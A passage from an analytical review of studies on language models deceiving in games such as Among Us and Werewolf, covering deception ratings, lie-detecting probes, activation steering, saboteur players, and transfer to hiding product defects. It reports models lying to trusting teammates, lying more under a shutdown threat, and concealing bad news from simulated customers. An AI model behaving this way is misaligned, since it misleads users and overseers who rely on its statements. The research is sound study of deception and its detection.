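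Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elo than the other models, but they played about as well as smaller models when they were crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that advances in frontier models were improving deception more than detection.

Random seat assignment could produce the same pattern. Each seat went to a randomly chosen model, so a model made up half of the impostor team but only a fifth of the crew. Even if models differed as much at detecting as at deceiving, their crewmate ratings would be closer together than their impostor ratings, because four other crewmates also influenced the result.

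Deception Elo also has the weakness that Mirakhor found in ratings based on wins, because it counts games in which the impostors simply survived until the 50-step limit. The ratings therefore show which models were effective impostors, and probably partly reflect their ability to deceive. They give little evidence of willingness to deceive, because the game rewarded every model for doing so. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso did not test whether the models with the highest ratings were less honest with users.

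### Do signs of lying learned elsewhere appear in the game?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also looked inside Phi-4, a Microsoft model, with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. They built theirs in three steps:

1. They gave Phi-4 contrasting examples from outside the game, including prompts that told it to pretend to be honest or dishonest.
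2. They recorded its internal numbers at the middle layer, the 20th of 40, for the last ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of each example.
3. They trained a logistic regression to tell the honest examples from the dishonest ones, and applied it to turns from Among Us.

One probe trained without data from the game reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, where 0.5 is chance. This looks like strong evidence that Phi-4 lies in the game the same way it does elsewhere.

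However, the probe may mostly have recognised who was an impostor. GPT-4o-mini labelled which turns were deceptive and was given each player's role. Its labels matched the roles closely, and 77% of the turns involved no speech. Phi-4's input also began by stating its role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might work for uninteresting reasons like this, and noticed that the probe reacted to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion". A stricter test would compare an impostor's lies with the same impostor's true statements.

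The examples used to train a probe also matter. A probe that is trained on "pretend you're dishonest" and then detects an impostor has generalised from one kind of pretending to another. We would expect this result equally under the role-play argument and the disposition argument.

The same probes failed on ordinary wrong answers to factual questions, when the model had not been told to be dishonest. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think this is because Phi-4 was still trying to answer truthfully. When they gave it the beginning of a false answer about what happens if you cross your eyes for too long, it continued by saying that the eyes get tired and sore, not that they get stuck. The probes therefore seem to respond to something like an instruction or plan to deceive, rather than to falsehood itself.

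*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) gives more reason for caution. It evaluates eight earlier probes on falsehoods that models produced while playing characters whose claims contradict the facts. Many of the probes missed these falsehoods, and all eight failed at least one of three tests for misleading correlations. A new probe did separate true statements from false ones under role play, which suggests that a model can keep track of the truth while its character denies it. If so, a werewolf's false claim differs internally from an honest mistake, as the minimal definition of a lie requires, though it could still be a lie told in play.

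### Can researchers make an impostor honest?

Researchers can also change a model's internal numbers and see whether it stops lying. If a change that makes the model more honest in ordinary conversation also stops it lying in Among Us, the two kinds of lying probably have something in common.

The first attempts to control a model's honesty by strengthening its internal features failed. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into thousands of features, each with an automatically written label. One feature labelled as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates very well, with an AUROC of 0.967. But when they strengthened features like this in Llama 3.3 70B, small increases had no effect and large ones made the model produce nonsense.

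*The Secret Agenda* reports similar failures with more than 100 features related to deception. Llama 3.3 70B kept lying about its team even when the researchers turned these features down as far as they would go, although the same method stopped it from mentioning bananas. In separate tests on Google's Gemma, most features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive while the model lied. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso may have been more successful at detection because they picked features by how they behaved on honest and dishonest examples rather than by their labels, which can be wrong.

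*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports much more success with the same Llama model. The researchers shifted only the two impostors' internal numbers in a direction associated with honesty. The crewmates' win rate rose from about 49% to about 95% with one version of the method and 80% with another.

Changing a model's internal activations can therefore make it less deceptive as an impostor, and it then loses more often. The win rate doesn't show how the impostors' behavior changed, since they could have lost by confessing, accusing less or killing fewer players. The result would link lying in the game to lying outside it much more convincingly if the direction used to change the activations was learned from ordinary questions rather than from Among Us.

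### When the other players have not agreed to the lie

The role-play argument depends mainly on consent, so cases in which the other players have not agreed to a particular deception are especially useful for testing it. Werewolf players, for example, expect the werewolves to lie to them but do not expect their own seer to be working for the werewolves.

Marylou Fauchard and three colleagues created this situation in *Even More Deception*, from July 2026. They used eight-player games with four villagers, a seer, a doctor and two werewolves, and changed the goal of one player while leaving its role alone. That player had one of three goals:

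- **Benevolent:** help its own team win, as usual.
- **Individualistic:** stay alive, whichever team wins.
- **Malevolent:** make its own team lose.

The experiments covered all four roles with Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini, with 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal. With everyone benevolent, the village won about 71% of games. Making one village player individualistic lowered this by an average of 14 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant in only one of the twelve combinations of model and village role, a doctor played by Qwen, but the average drop across all twelve is probably real.

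A malevolent player did more damage. The village's win rate fell significantly in all twelve combinations, by as much as 57 points when the saboteur was the seer. Some of this drop comes from the saboteur voting with the other side rather than from deception. Six players against two effectively become five against three, even if the saboteur says nothing.

The saboteurs concealed their goals fairly well. Their private reasoning fell into distinct groups by goal, but their public speeches largely overlapped. Fauchard and colleagues asked the other players twice a day whether anyone was secretly pursuing a different goal, and more than 90% of the time the players said nobody was.

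That answer may partly reflect the prompt, which offered "None" as an option and did not say that a saboteur was present, so "None" was a safe guess. The speeches did contain some clues. About 36% of a benevolent seer's speeches revealed its role, compared with 22% of a malevolent seer's and 20% of an individualistic one's. Individualistic doctors played by Qwen also protected themselves on 38% of nights, up from 6%, but the other players could not see this. The speech figures come from counting set phrases, so they are better for comparing goals than as exact rates.

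These games show that models can deceive teammates who trust them, which the rules of Werewolf don't lead anyone to expect. They don't show that the models were inclined to do so, because the prompt assigned the goal. A defender of the role-play argument would say that the model was now playing a traitor instead of a seer. To test whether a model is willing to betray its teammates, researchers would have to give a seer its normal goal and a private reason to betray the village, then see whether it did.

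Two other studies change the rules about lying. In *The Secret Agenda*'s scene, a law within the game forbids lying, but nobody enforces it and the incoming president can pardon offenders. All 38 models that the researchers counted lied about their side at least once. This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers tried each model between two and 30 times, and a model that lied only 20% of the time would have an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten trials. The models may also have treated the ban as part of the plot, since it came with a possible pardon.

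*Lying to Win* (2026) uses twenty questions, a game in which lying is against the rules. The researchers ran parallel versions of each game to look for logical contradictions in a model's answers. When the prompt threatened the model with shutdown, they counted deception in 42% of cases for Qwen-3-235B, about 27% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and none for GPT-4o.

This is evidence against the idea that models lie only when a game permits it. Some of the contradictions could have occurred because the model had not settled on an object, as Shanahan and colleagues described, but that would not explain why a threat made them more common. The role-play argument also offers an explanation for the lie, since Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an AI that fights for its survival is a stock character in science fiction, and that a suitable prompt can bring it out. But the lie is no less of a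 problem, because nobody in the game had agreed to it.

### What a developer's rules could settle

Whether a lie in Mafia is a fault also depends on what the model's developer wants it to do. If the developer's honesty rules cover only what the model says in its own name, the model can invent an alibi as an impostor without breaking them, and refusing to lie would make it a worse player but no more obedient. The same alibi would break rules that forbid misleading any person, even in play.

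An exception for games would leave harder cases open. A rule could allow a werewolf to lie to people who know they are playing Werewolf, but still forbid a seer from betraying its own team or a player from continuing a deception after the game ends. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, Fauchard and colleagues, and He and colleagues did not compare their models' behaviour with any developer's published rules on games or fiction, so their results don't show whether a model that lied was disobeying its developer or behaving as intended.

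### Does practice at deceiving carry over?

The most direct evidence comes from the 290 conversations in which He and colleagues gave their game-trained Qwen3-4B a reason to hide bad news. The full results include the model before any training:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Fine-tuned on winning play | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
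| After 180 reinforcement learning updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

The share of truthful conversations rose after fine-tuning, even though the training examples included games that deceivers had won. It should have fallen if learning to deceive in games made a model generally less honest. When asked about a product with a broken zipper, the model would say before fine-tuning that it knew of no problems, but it was more likely to mention the zipper afterward. The two slight drops in the share after later reinforcement learning were not statistically significant.

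The shift from false statements towards deception that is harder to check did carry over. This is some evidence that a style of deceiving learned in a game also appears outside it, which a strict version of the role-play argument would not predict.

Several other explanations are possible. When the model imitated other models' winning play, it may have picked up their other habits along with their tactics. Its replies also became about half as long, and reinforcement learning made its speech more repetitive. A vague reply can count as a partial lie whatever caused the vagueness. The model also learned to play the honest side, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of practicing deception. That would require comparing a copy trained only as a deceiver with one trained only as an honest player and one trained on games without hidden roles.

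The conversations were also staged, with GPT-6-Luna playing the human and judging the replies. They test whether training carries over from a game to another kind of acted scene. Results from one small model are also weak evidence about larger ones. He and colleagues did not measure honesty with real users, and neither did Golechha and Garriga-Alonso or Fauchard and colleagues.
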